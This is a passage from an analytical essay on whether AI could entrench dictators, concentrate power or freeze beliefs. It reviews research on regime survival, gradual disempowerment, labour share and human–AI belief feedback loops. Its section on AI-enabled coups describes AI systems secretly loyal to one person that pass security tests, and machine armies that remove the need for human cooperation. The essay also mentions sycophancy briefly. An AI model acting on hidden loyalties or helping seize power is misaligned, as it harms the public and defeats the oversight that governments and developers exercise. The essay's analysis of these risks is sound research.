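A participant in the online discussion *Forever Leaders* objects that the four-year average could hide a few extreme cases, because dictators vary greatly in how long they rule. The average gain would be four years if every dictator gained four, but also if 99 out of 100 gained nothing and the last gained 400. Sandberg observes that rulers become safer as they get rid of their competitors, which makes the uneven pattern more plausible. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Caplan thinks they would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

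Research on what follows a dictator's death complicates Caplan's argument further. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes a study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime survived through the following year. When dictators left office in any other way, including through coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, only 43% of regimes lasted that long. Selection must explain part of the gap, because a regime that suffers a coup or a civil war was probably in trouble already.

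Combining these results with Sandberg's averages gives a rough estimate of how much ageing contributes to regime collapse. An average rule of 12 years implies that about 8.3% of dictators leave office each year. Without ageing, the average is 16 years, which implies about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for about 2 percentage points. If regimes end after 13% of natural deaths and 57% of other exits, then about 3.8% of regimes end each year with ageing and 3.6% without it. The calculation mixes two sets of data and treats the risks as constant, but even large errors would leave ageing as a minor cause of regime collapse.

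Caplan could accept all of this, because his concern about succession includes changes in policy as well as collapse. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both lasted well over a year after Stalin and Mao died, so a study of regime survival would count both successions as successful. Yet Caplan thinks the new leaders in both cases abandoned the old policies. A ruler's ageing seems to have a large effect on a regime's policies and a much smaller one on its survival. An ageless ruler would therefore be most useful to a regime that was already safe from being overthrown.

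Dictators are getting older even without such medicine. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. This may be because people live longer or because dictators have become better at staying in power. The second explanation is more worrying, because it would mean that dictators have become harder to remove by the means that usually end their rule.

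### New technology and new values

Inventions can end a political order by changing which values help people succeed. Agriculture led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality. Inventions can also change which ideas spread, as the printing press did when it helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that new inventions could stop threatening the political order even before technological maturity, if one coalition were so dominant, and had so many loyal AIs, that no new technology could help a weak faction overtake it.

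A ruling group would have to survive a long period of rapid invention before reaching either point. AGI would speed up the changes that have unsettled earlier rulers, and the group could not know in advance which inventions would help its opponents. Caplan concedes that fax machines and photocopiers undermined totalitarian states by helping people organize and learn about the outside world. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that new technology could make it easier for resistance movements to share information. AI would probably worsen this source of instability for some time before removing it. A group could avoid the danger by stopping research, but only if nobody outside its control continued.

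### Rebellion and the need for helpers

Rebellions have succeeded when the army or the security services joined them or stood aside, and when the rebels defeated a regime whose supporters fought for it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that loyal AI in critical posts would rule out mutiny and desertion, and that a large enough advantage in power would let the regime defeat everyone else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a ruler's need for human supporters. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Because all of them can refuse to cooperate, some power is spread throughout society. If AI could do their jobs, a person who wanted to seize power would no longer have to persuade many others to join in, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

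They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them, most dangerously in the armed forces.
- Somebody inside an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person.
- A few people could keep for themselves AI that surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development.

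Automation could also strengthen a ruler after a coup. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a country needs the labour that people withdraw, so these protests might achieve nothing if machines could take over the work. The ruler could even replace the people who helped with the coup. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such a ruler would have an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power".

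The best reason to think that AI could keep dictators in power longer is that it could protect them from overthrow, which ends far more dictatorships than old age does. How well it protected them would depend on how much work AI had taken over. AI could give a ruler better tools for surveillance, censorship and propaganda than earlier dictators had, but while soldiers, farmers and electricians were still human, the ruler would depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

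A ruler who did replace everyone with AI would depend on the AI instead. If AI systems can have secret loyalties that pass security tests, the ruler's own systems might secretly serve an engineer, a rival or a foreign state. Human officers have to find and trust one another before they can conspire, but in an army run by copies of one AI system, whatever turns one copy against the ruler could turn them all. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, partly to make a coup harder. A dictator might want to do the same for self-protection, but would then depend partly on other people again.

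### Estimates of the risk

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which its author also posted on the forum LessWrong under the name nonplus. One of its estimates is a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment.

Heads of government are involved in more than half of this risk. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leaders add up to about 8%. They are less likely mainly because the company's own government can notice its growing power and stop it. This makes an alliance between a company and a head of government especially dangerous, because the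 official best placed to stop the company is helping it.

nonplus gives wide ranges around these numbers and says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. The model can keep the judgments consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence for them. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, since it rests on a reason that other people can check: whether governments really can see and restrain the companies in their territory.

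The 23% also looks very different from earlier estimates, partly because it answers a different question.

| Source | Outcome | Period or assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | Roughly the next century | Below 1% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | About 23% |

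If the two assumptions in the last row have a 40% chance of both coming true, this risk is about 9% from that branch. The people in control might also rule mildly, whereas Caplan and 80,000 Hours are concerned only with totalitarian rulers.

These differences don't explain the whole gap. 80,000 Hours gives a dictator who has the technical means to entrench a regime, and tries to, only a 5% chance of success, so the risk would be 5% even if one such attempt were certain. Its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and it stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. The deepest disagreement seems to be about whether people who used AI to win control could keep it.

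### From seizing power to keeping it

80,000 Hours describes three steps to stable totalitarianism. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, then dominate a large part of the world, and then entrench itself by eliminating the forces that could change it. The first step needs no new technology, since about half of all countries are already autocracies. No regime so far has completed both of the other steps. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice, but it does not dominate any other country.

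A successful coup completes even less of the path, because it only decides who holds power in one state on one day. To turn that into a lasting freeze, the group would have to do several more things:

- Survive the first years, when new rulers are most likely to fall, and finish replacing the people who could still refuse to obey.
- Stay united, or end up as one person. Two dozen rulers who share control of an AI army have to agree on whose orders it follows, and any of them might use AI against the others.
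- Subdue foreign rivals, or reach a settlement with them that lasts.
- Arrange a succession that changes nothing, perhaps by handing power to designed successors or to AI that enforces a constitution, and prevent value drift in whatever takes over.
- Keep wanting the same things, or make it impossible to act on a change of mind.

If each of these five had an independent 80% chance of success, the group would manage all of them only about a third of the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since an overwhelming lead in AI would help with most of them. A group with such a lead would therefore have a better than one-in-three chance of managing all five, while the chance for a group that took power with a temporary advantage would be well below that.

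A lead in AI helps least with the last requirement. In Caplan's account, the heirs of Stalin and Mao chose to relax their rule even though they had the means to continue it. An ageless dictator with a loyal machine army could make the same choice after 50 or 500 years, out of boredom, remorse or curiosity. Their subjects would have no means of changing the regime, but the rulers could still change it unless they gave up their own freedom to do so.

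## The view that automation could fix the social order without a dictator

A social order could become very hard to change even if nobody set out to control it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. People exert some influence explicitly, by voting, striking or refusing to buy a product. But Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence because institutions and ideologies depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to spread it.

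AI could end institutions' need for people. If machines did the work, guarded the borders and produced most news and entertainment, institutions could drift away from what people want without any obvious break. Problems in one area would also spread to others, because companies can turn wealth into political influence and use that influence to become wealthier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may get richer, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in human extinction. Only relative disempowerment resembles the comfortable kind of stagnation.

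### From automated work to weaker representation

One of the loops in their argument runs through the government's budget:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, because a company that refuses has higher costs than its rivals. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Income moves from wages to the owners of AI.
2. The government collects less tax from wages and more from AI profits. Its budget no longer depends on a healthy, educated and cooperative population.
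3. Officials have less reason to listen to citizens. Elections continue, but the government risks little by withdrawing a right or a benefit, since a strike would not stop production and automated police would not refuse orders.
4. Citizens who want to slow automation have little to bargain with, while AI companies have more money for lobbying. The companies win lighter rules and replace more workers.

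Nobody in this loop has to plan a coup. Managers cut costs, ministers look for revenue and lobbyists do their jobs.

The claim that officials would stop listening to citizens is the least certain part of this view. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights largely because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocracies invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. But people can also have influence without being needed in these ways. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet politicians court them because they vote. Pensioners may keep this influence partly because younger people expect to grow old too.

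### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue and less on taxing their citizens. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews the research on how such income affects politics. The evidence is strongest for dictatorships. From 1960 until his review, no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully transitioned to democracy. An analysis pooling 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

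Research on existing democracies is less conclusive, partly because few of them have much oil. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and some find that it can help bring down poorer ones. Local studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina find that windfalls keep elected officials in office longer. One interpretation is that oil protects whatever regime a country already has. If AI income did the same, it would make both dictatorships and democracies harder to replace. That would be closer to a fixed social order than to the decline of democracy that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

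Researchers also disagree about whether taxation explains oil's political effects. A field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district supports the idea that taxpayers demand more of their government. People who received a treatment about taxation began to monitor officials more closely, while people who received one about windfalls did not. But the support from comparisons between countries is fragile, and most other minerals do not seem to have the same political effects as oil.

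The political scientists Haber and Menaldo questioned whether oil has these effects at all. When they used data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences between countries, the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed. Andersen and Ross dispute their analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2012). In Ross's account, oil began to obstruct democracy only after governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s and took income that foreign companies had kept. His review favours this explanation, though he is a party to the dispute.

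If he is right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI would resemble an oil state after nationalization. A government that had to tax powerful private companies would depend on them and have less freedom, but this might do nothing for citizens. The comparison with oil probably understates the danger in another respect, because oil replaces citizens only as taxpayers, while AI could also replace the soldiers and officials that oil states still need.

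### A society that outsiders can no longer change

L Rudolf L, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, gives a reason to expect stagnation as well as a loss of influence. Capital here means factories, data centres and software, and the money to pay for them. At present, exceptional talent is hard to buy because it is rare and hard to recognize, and the people who have it often care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. The Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

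With AI that could do any job, anyone with enough money could run many copies of an AI as good as the best engineer. An investor could start hundreds of companies without human founders. Rudolf considers how people without wealth or office have changed the world, through business, science, ideas, politics, religion and war, and expects AI to make nearly all these routes harder. Politics might be affected least, because voters may insist on human politicians. Those who already had capital when AI replaced labour would keep their advantage. Even the best case would be something like a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives well but has no way to move up, and a person's importance depends on what their relatives did before AGI.

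Differences in wealth might also grow by themselves. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains the economist Thomas Piketty's point that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. If a large fortune grew by 6% a year and a small one by 4%, the ratio between them would increase almost sevenfold in a century.

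But the same owners would not necessarily stay on top. A reader of Rudolf's essay points out that some owners are more patient, so those who spend less now would slowly gain influence. The argument for a fixed order is more convincing for people who start with nothing to invest.

### Carvalho's worst case

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), describes a much worse outcome as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would have extreme consequences. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but needed them to grow food, whereas the owners of advanced AI and robots might not need anybody.

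Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it pays workers, sells cars and buys what it needs, and the government taxes many of these transactions. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that grow its food, sew its clothes and clean its house. The government would have no sales or wages to tax, and GDP could shrink while the family lived in luxury. Rich people who lived this way would have no material reason to support public schools, hospitals or a universal basic income, and in the extreme case they might leave everyone else to die.

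The government in Carvalho's scenario is too poor to help its citizens, while the one in Kulveit and colleagues' loop is rich enough to ignore them. Carvalho's scenario is also closer to collapse than to a freeze, because the democratic state and the international order eventually disappear.

Another part of his argument suggests why the change could be hard to reverse. A student who learns that AI has gone from beating half of human programmers to beating 85% of them has less reason to learn programming. The next group of programmers is then weaker, so companies automate more of the work, and young people have fewer skilled adults to learn from. If this continued for a generation or two, a government could not restore people's bargaining power just by restricting AI, because too few people would know how to do the work.

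### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of national income would probably fall, and in the United States it is falling. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported in December that workers' combined income had dropped below half of GDP for the first time since 1929.

The decline started long before generative AI. A separate official measure for nonfarm businesses fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks the productivity gains behind the growing gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. S&P Global (2026) reports the opposing view that AI has been a leading cause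 since the pandemic, partly because companies are investing heavily in data centres.

Both views could be partly right. From 2000 to mid-2026, the official measure fell by an average of about 0.7% a year. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives a fall of 1.6% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twice that pace. A faster fall would be expected if AI had added to an older trend, but one year is too short to tell.

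Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, objects that not all non-wage income goes to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68%, while taxes on production and imports rose by 87% and rental income, which includes the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes, rose by 92%. After-tax profits rose by 113%, but Long stresses that companies kept much of this money to invest. That point is weaker, because retained profits still belong to shareholders.

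Even if AI had clearly caused the whole decline, this would support only the claim that machines are replacing workers. It would not show that the government had come to depend on AI profits for revenue, that officials had become less responsive or that voters could no longer reverse the change. Workers' share of income also doesn't measure how much a country needs them. Power-station staff, for example, earn a tiny part of national income but could bring a country to a halt.

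Wages are also a poor guide, because rising wages today would be consistent with either continued growth or a later collapse. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages could rise forever if there were always enough complex work left for humans. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on this research, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

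### Whether voters would act in time

Gradual change gives people time to notice it, and citizens of democracies can still vote for redistribution. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest movements, political conflict and changes in public attitudes that could slow or redirect automation. People may react strongly to the expectation of advanced AI, well before it takes their jobs.

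A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that citizens start with 100 points of influence, that automation removes 10 of them, and that each lost point leads to the loss of another g points. If g is less than 1, the total loss is:

10 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.9, citizens eventually lose all 100 points. If a political backlash reduces g to 0.6, they lose 25 and the process stops. Nobody can measure influence this precisely, but the two sides in effect disagree about the size of g. Kulveit and colleagues give many reasons why it might be high, and Jedlička gives several why it might be lower, but neither paper estimates it.

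The Industrial Revolution is an encouraging precedent because, as Carvalho notes, advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. But workers then could shut down factories, so voters who want similar protection from AI have a better chance of getting it if they demand it while employers still need them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone, but they set aside how the state would raise the money.

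Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make people more dependent, because a government that provides everyone's income has a new way to control them. This is a good reason to be careful about how the payments work, but it does not refute the objection. Many pensioners depend on the state for most of their income and still have plenty of political influence. A payment that voters protected in a constitution would also be harder to withdraw than one ministers could cut in the next budget.

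### Whether wider ownership would be enough

Governments could instead give everybody a share in the companies that own AI. Shares can carry voting rights as well as income, so they might preserve some economic power that a monthly payment would not.

Carvalho's discussion of corporate control suggests a difficulty, since one investor can control many companies without being entitled to most of their profits. Suppose an investor holds 51% of a company, which holds 51% of ten others, each of which holds 51% of ten more. If each of the three layers is worth $100 billion, the investor controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30% of their profits. Millions of people could own the remaining shares and have no say in how anyone used the AI. Carvalho therefore wants competition regulators to look at who controls companies across the whole economy, as well as market shares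 in each industry.

Equal ownership might not last, either. People could sell their shares, and if large holdings kept earning higher returns, wealth would concentrate again. Wider ownership would therefore protect people's income more reliably than their influence. To protect their influence, governments would have to limit concentrated control and keep courts that could enforce small owners' rights against large ones.

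### Losing influence while society changes faster

People could also lose influence in a society that was changing faster than ever. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up cultural change by producing and testing new ideas at a rate no human society could match. The economy could also grow rapidly, as AI-run companies built vast computing centres for purposes few people understood. Contestability would be gone, because elections and strikes would no longer change much, but laws, companies and beliefs might rarely last a decade.

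Disempowerment and stagnation are therefore different claims, and either can be true without the other:

| | Society keeps changing | Society stays much the same |
|---|---|---|
| People have influence | Today's democracies | A country that could amend its constitution but is happy with it |
| People have little influence | A fast-growing economy run by AI | A comfortable society with a permanent upper class |

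*Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect people to lose influence, but few to expect society to stop changing afterwards. Rudolf's essay tries to supply those reasons by arguing that outsiders could no longer challenge the people on top. But the challenge might come from elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Today's owners could similarly lose their place to newer AI companies, or to AI systems that nobody fully controlled. Power at the top would then keep changing hands, while most people remained stuck where they were.

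## The view that people and AI models could entrench each other's beliefs

Beliefs could stop changing even if nobody seized power and people kept their jobs and their votes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from human writing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and these models could keep passing the same ideas back and forth until one set of beliefs dominates and the alternatives shrink or vanish. The paper calls this end state "lock-in". The dominant beliefs could be false, such as that the Sun circles the Earth, or harmful, such as that slavery is acceptable.

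### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose many people have a vague impression that a certain herbal tea helps with insomnia. The loop would then work like this:

1. A company trains a model on what people write and on which answers they prefer, so the model picks up the impression.
2. Users ask about the tea, and the model answers in the tone of an expert that it probably works.
3. The users treat the answer as a second opinion and become more confident.
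4. They write about the tea with more confidence, and the company trains its next model on the result.

Nobody has tested the tea at any point. In the third step, users mistakenly count the model's answer as independent evidence, although it came partly from them. The company makes the same mistake in reverse if it treats users' preferences as independent of what earlier models told them.

### The trust threshold

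To work out when this loop leads a group to a wrong belief, Qiu and colleagues imagine one AI and a group of users who all want to know the same quantity, such as how many minutes of sleep the tea adds. In every round, each user makes a new measurement with some random error. A user who relied only on their own measurements would approach the truth over time. But the users also receive the AI's estimate, and the AI receives theirs.

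Each estimate comes with a level of confidence, which the recipient multiplies by a trust factor. A factor of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full, and a factor of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. Confidence then adds up as follows:

User's confidence = own evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's confidence = own evidence + λ₁ × total confidence of all users

Here λ₁ is the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the AI. If there are N participants, of whom N − 1 are users, each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by:

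(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everybody's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group settles on a false value and stays there. With 100 users and one AI, a small difference in trust decides the outcome:

| Trust each way | Multiplier per round trip | Weight of one observation's echo after 10 trips | After 20 trips | Where the group ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
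| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.01 | The truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | The truth, but overconfident on the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 45 | A false belief |

At a trust of 0.09, the echoes die away. People still count each observation about five times in total, but they do this for old and new observations alike, so the relative weights stay correct. At 0.11, the echoes grow. Those of the earliest observations have had the longest time to grow, so they outweigh a new measurement, which enters at its true weight.

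The proof shows that the group's final belief will be "false" only in the sense that it won't exactly match the truth, and the error may be small. For the group with a trust of 0.11, the paper's equations imply a final error of only about 2–3% of the typical error in a single measurement, because 100 people have pooled many rounds of evidence before the belief becomes fixed. The group would still be far too confident in its estimate for the tea. The danger is much greater if the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, or if the right answer changes after people have stopped responding to new evidence. The formal model includes neither case, since its measurement errors are independent and the quantity being measured never changes.

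The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. If trust stayed the same however many people used the AI, a trust of only 0.00004 each way would be enough with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues warn against this reading in a footnote, because people give each member of a large group less weight. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

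This concession could change the conclusion. If the AI averages its users' beliefs instead of adding them up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the size of the group cancels out. The loop then runs away only if λ₂ is above 1, meaning users give the AI's estimate more weight than its stated confidence warrants. Some people may do that, but this condition is much harder to meet than a trust of 0.11. Qiu and colleagues don't measure either kind of trust in real users and models, so we can't tell from the formula which side of the threshold society is on.

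The proof also extends to users who differ in how much they trust the AI, and to trust that changes slowly. It does not cover a sudden collapse of trust, such as one after a scandal.

### A simulation with artificial people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. In each round, the authority drew on the group's beliefs to give an opinion, and each person then updated their belief according to a preset level of trust.

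The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending, and another was whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The other two were whether falling populations are good for future generations and whether public debate has become stupider since 2016.

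A stronger model scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. The group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. Opinions about Ginsburg were divided at first, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds almost everyone was close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain part of this result. They required the artificial people to state their belief in fewer than ten words, avoid calling the issue complex and take an unambiguous stance. These rules would push a group towards the extremes even if the loop only made its members more alike. The artificial people were also copies of one model, so they probably differed from one another less than 100 real people would.

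They also never received any new evidence about the topics. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) describes a simulation that places AI agents in an economy where their actions have consequences. Their collective opinions closely followed what happened in that economy, and growing inequality coincided with polarization rather than agreement. People experience the consequences of some issues and only hear about others, so they are more likely to notice a false belief about their wages than one about a judge's legacy.

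### Evidence from ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over one year. They looked for diversity loss, a measured fall in the variety of ideas that a group expresses. Diversity loss is much weaker than a freeze, but it should appear earlier.

They first used AI to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts by drawing two concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contains both:

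D = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number on the shared branch. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of a thousand, D is 0.5. D is 1 when the concepts are completely unrelated and 0 when they are identical. The main analysis covers value-laden concepts, meaning those about morality, politics or religion.

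The simplest test is whether variety fell over the year. Variety in value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have changed which tasks they gave to each model, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this would not explain the opposite trends in value-laden concepts.

Their second test checks whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to an updated model. This method, called a regression kink design, fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then compares their slopes where they meet. Many other influences, such as growth in the number of users, change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests that the update caused it, though an unrelated event in the same week could also produce one.

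On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data. Most of the other measures showed the same change at two of those updates. At the later GPT-3.5 update, however, four of the six measures showed no significant fall, and one of those four pointed upward.

Finally, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the falls came simply from people joining or leaving. They controlled for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. All six measures pointed towards lower variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the other three were far above it. None had a p-value below about 0.008, which a strict correction for running six tests would require, though this correction is harsh when the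 measures overlap.

These results are some evidence that updates narrowed what people talked about with ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence for the whole loop. A new model could change people's questions because it was better at certain tasks, whether or not its developers had trained it on users' beliefs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar models trained with and without recent user data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want AI companies, which have the necessary data, to run randomized experiments.

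What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Someone who begins limiting their ChatGPT use to tax questions will express fewer ideas there without having fewer ideas. And a group's beliefs can become less varied for a good reason, such as when evidence settles a dispute.

### When the right answer keeps changing

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models a society whose circumstances keep changing, so that old values gradually stop working. Everyone in this society has a personal AI assistant, which updates its estimate of its user's values as it learns more about them.

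Four things change a person's values in this model: random exploration, the influence of friends, experience of what works in present conditions, and the assistant. Because the assistant's picture comes from the user's past, it pulls them back towards the person they used to be. If conditions change at a steady speed, the user's values end up behind by a fixed number of time steps:

Lag = (a + r) / (r × w)

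Here a is the assistant's influence on the user, r is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. At the paper's default settings, a and r are 0.1 and w is 0.05, which gives a lag of 40 steps. The lag would be 20 steps with no AI influence and 120 with an influence of 0.5. If the influence stayed at its default but the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be 24 steps.

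People's values can lag behind their circumstances without freezing, because they still change as fast as the circumstances do. Values don't freeze after a sudden upheaval either. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the effects of any such shock eventually fade. They describe a population under strong AI influence as trapped in outdated values after an extreme shock, but their simulation ran for only 150 steps. According to their equations for a single user, closing half the gap between values and circumstances would take about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 at the default setting and 80 with an influence of 0.5. The paper does not tie its steps to real time, but if a step were a year, 80 steps would be a lifetime.

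The two models reach different conclusions because they treat old evidence differently. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence accumulates until new observations hardly affect beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues assume that experience influences people as strongly after a century as on the first day. Whether AI could freeze beliefs or only delay changes in them depends largely on which assumption is closer to the truth.

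Users might not notice that they were falling behind. In the DeepMind model, people rely on an assistant according to how well it matches their values rather than how well its advice works. If the user's and the assistant's values are out of date in the same way, the user sees no reason to stop relying on it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, would make any mismatch harder to see.

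### Double stagnation

So far, circumstances have changed whatever people thought. But laws, schools and workplaces partly reflect what people already value, so a public that changes slowly can hold its institutions back. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", and give the resulting speed of social change as:

Speed = outside pressure / (1 + (k / w) × (1 + a / r))

In the model, k measures how strongly institutions follow current public values, and outside pressure is the speed at which technology and other forces would change society by themselves. If k equals w, society would change at half that speed with no AI influence, a third of it at the default setting, and a seventh of it with an influence of 0.5.

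AI therefore causes only part of the slowdown in this example. Without AI, society would still move at half speed, just because institutions follow the public. The formula also oddly implies that institutions change more slowly when they respond more closely to public opinion. The speed reaches zero only if one of the settings takes an extreme value, so "stagnation" here means slower change, not a halt.

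Slower change could also be good. Tomašev and colleagues assume that adapting to new conditions makes people better off, but they acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for example when a government erodes human rights. An assistant that kept reminding people of their old values might then protect them. The researchers also leave out the replacement of older generations by younger ones, which has often helped new values spread. A child growing up after an upheaval would have no old values to return to, unless the assistant had learned them from the parents.

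### Poor consensus and developer-set values

A population can also agree on values that suit nobody. For example, a desert region and a rainy one may need different customs about water. On a scale where the best customs for the desert are +1 and those for the rainy region are −1, each region ends up close to its own ideal if people learn mainly from experience. Tomašev and colleagues show that if people mainly copy one another across regions, both regions approach 0, where customs are too wasteful for the desert and too strict for the rainy region.

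The poor consensus comes entirely from social pressure. Once conditions stop changing, each assistant's picture of its user catches up, and the assistant no longer influences the user's beliefs. The result is therefore not evidence that personal assistants make everyone alike.

Assistants do draw the regions together when their developers build in values of their own. Companies already train models to follow written principles, sometimes called a constitution. In an extension of the model, these principles pull every assistant towards the same fixed point, and the assistants pull their users towards it too. Suppose the two regions never communicate, the developer's values lie at 0, and the principles shape the assistant as strongly as the user does. At the default settings, the regions would end up at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as they should be. This effect remains even when nothing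 else is changing, unlike the backward pull of an ordinary assistant.

But developers who built in no values would leave their models to repeat whatever users believed. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that a model that repeats a misconception helps to entrench it. They argue that developers should set a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and let models adapt to local values only above that minimum. They want developers to test accuracy against outcomes, such as whether a model's forecasts come true, instead of asking whether users liked the answer.

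This would weaken the loop in Qiu and colleagues' model by reducing λ₁, the weight the AI gives to users' opinions. It works best for factual questions. No forecast can settle how much freedom a society should give up for security, and if every model gave one developer's answer, people would have fewer places to hear other answers.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a different remedy, in which an assistant reduces its influence when its user has not adapted to new conditions. In their simulations, this works well if the assistant also updates its picture of the user faster. In practice, somebody would have to decide which values suited the new conditions, and developers could thereby regain the power to steer people, which the remedy was meant to limit.

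### Forces that could weaken the loop

Qiu and colleagues name two things that could lead people and AI away from false beliefs: human fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from people. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs, so that it learns from results instead of opinions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises a related objection to a separate model in which heavy use of AI erodes shared knowledge: that model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge itself.

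Independent evidence is not enough by itself, however. Every user in Qiu and colleagues' model steadily receives it, but above the threshold, echoed beliefs outweigh it. Independent abilities would help if developers relied on them instead of users' beliefs. That seems realistic in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, but much less realistic in politics.

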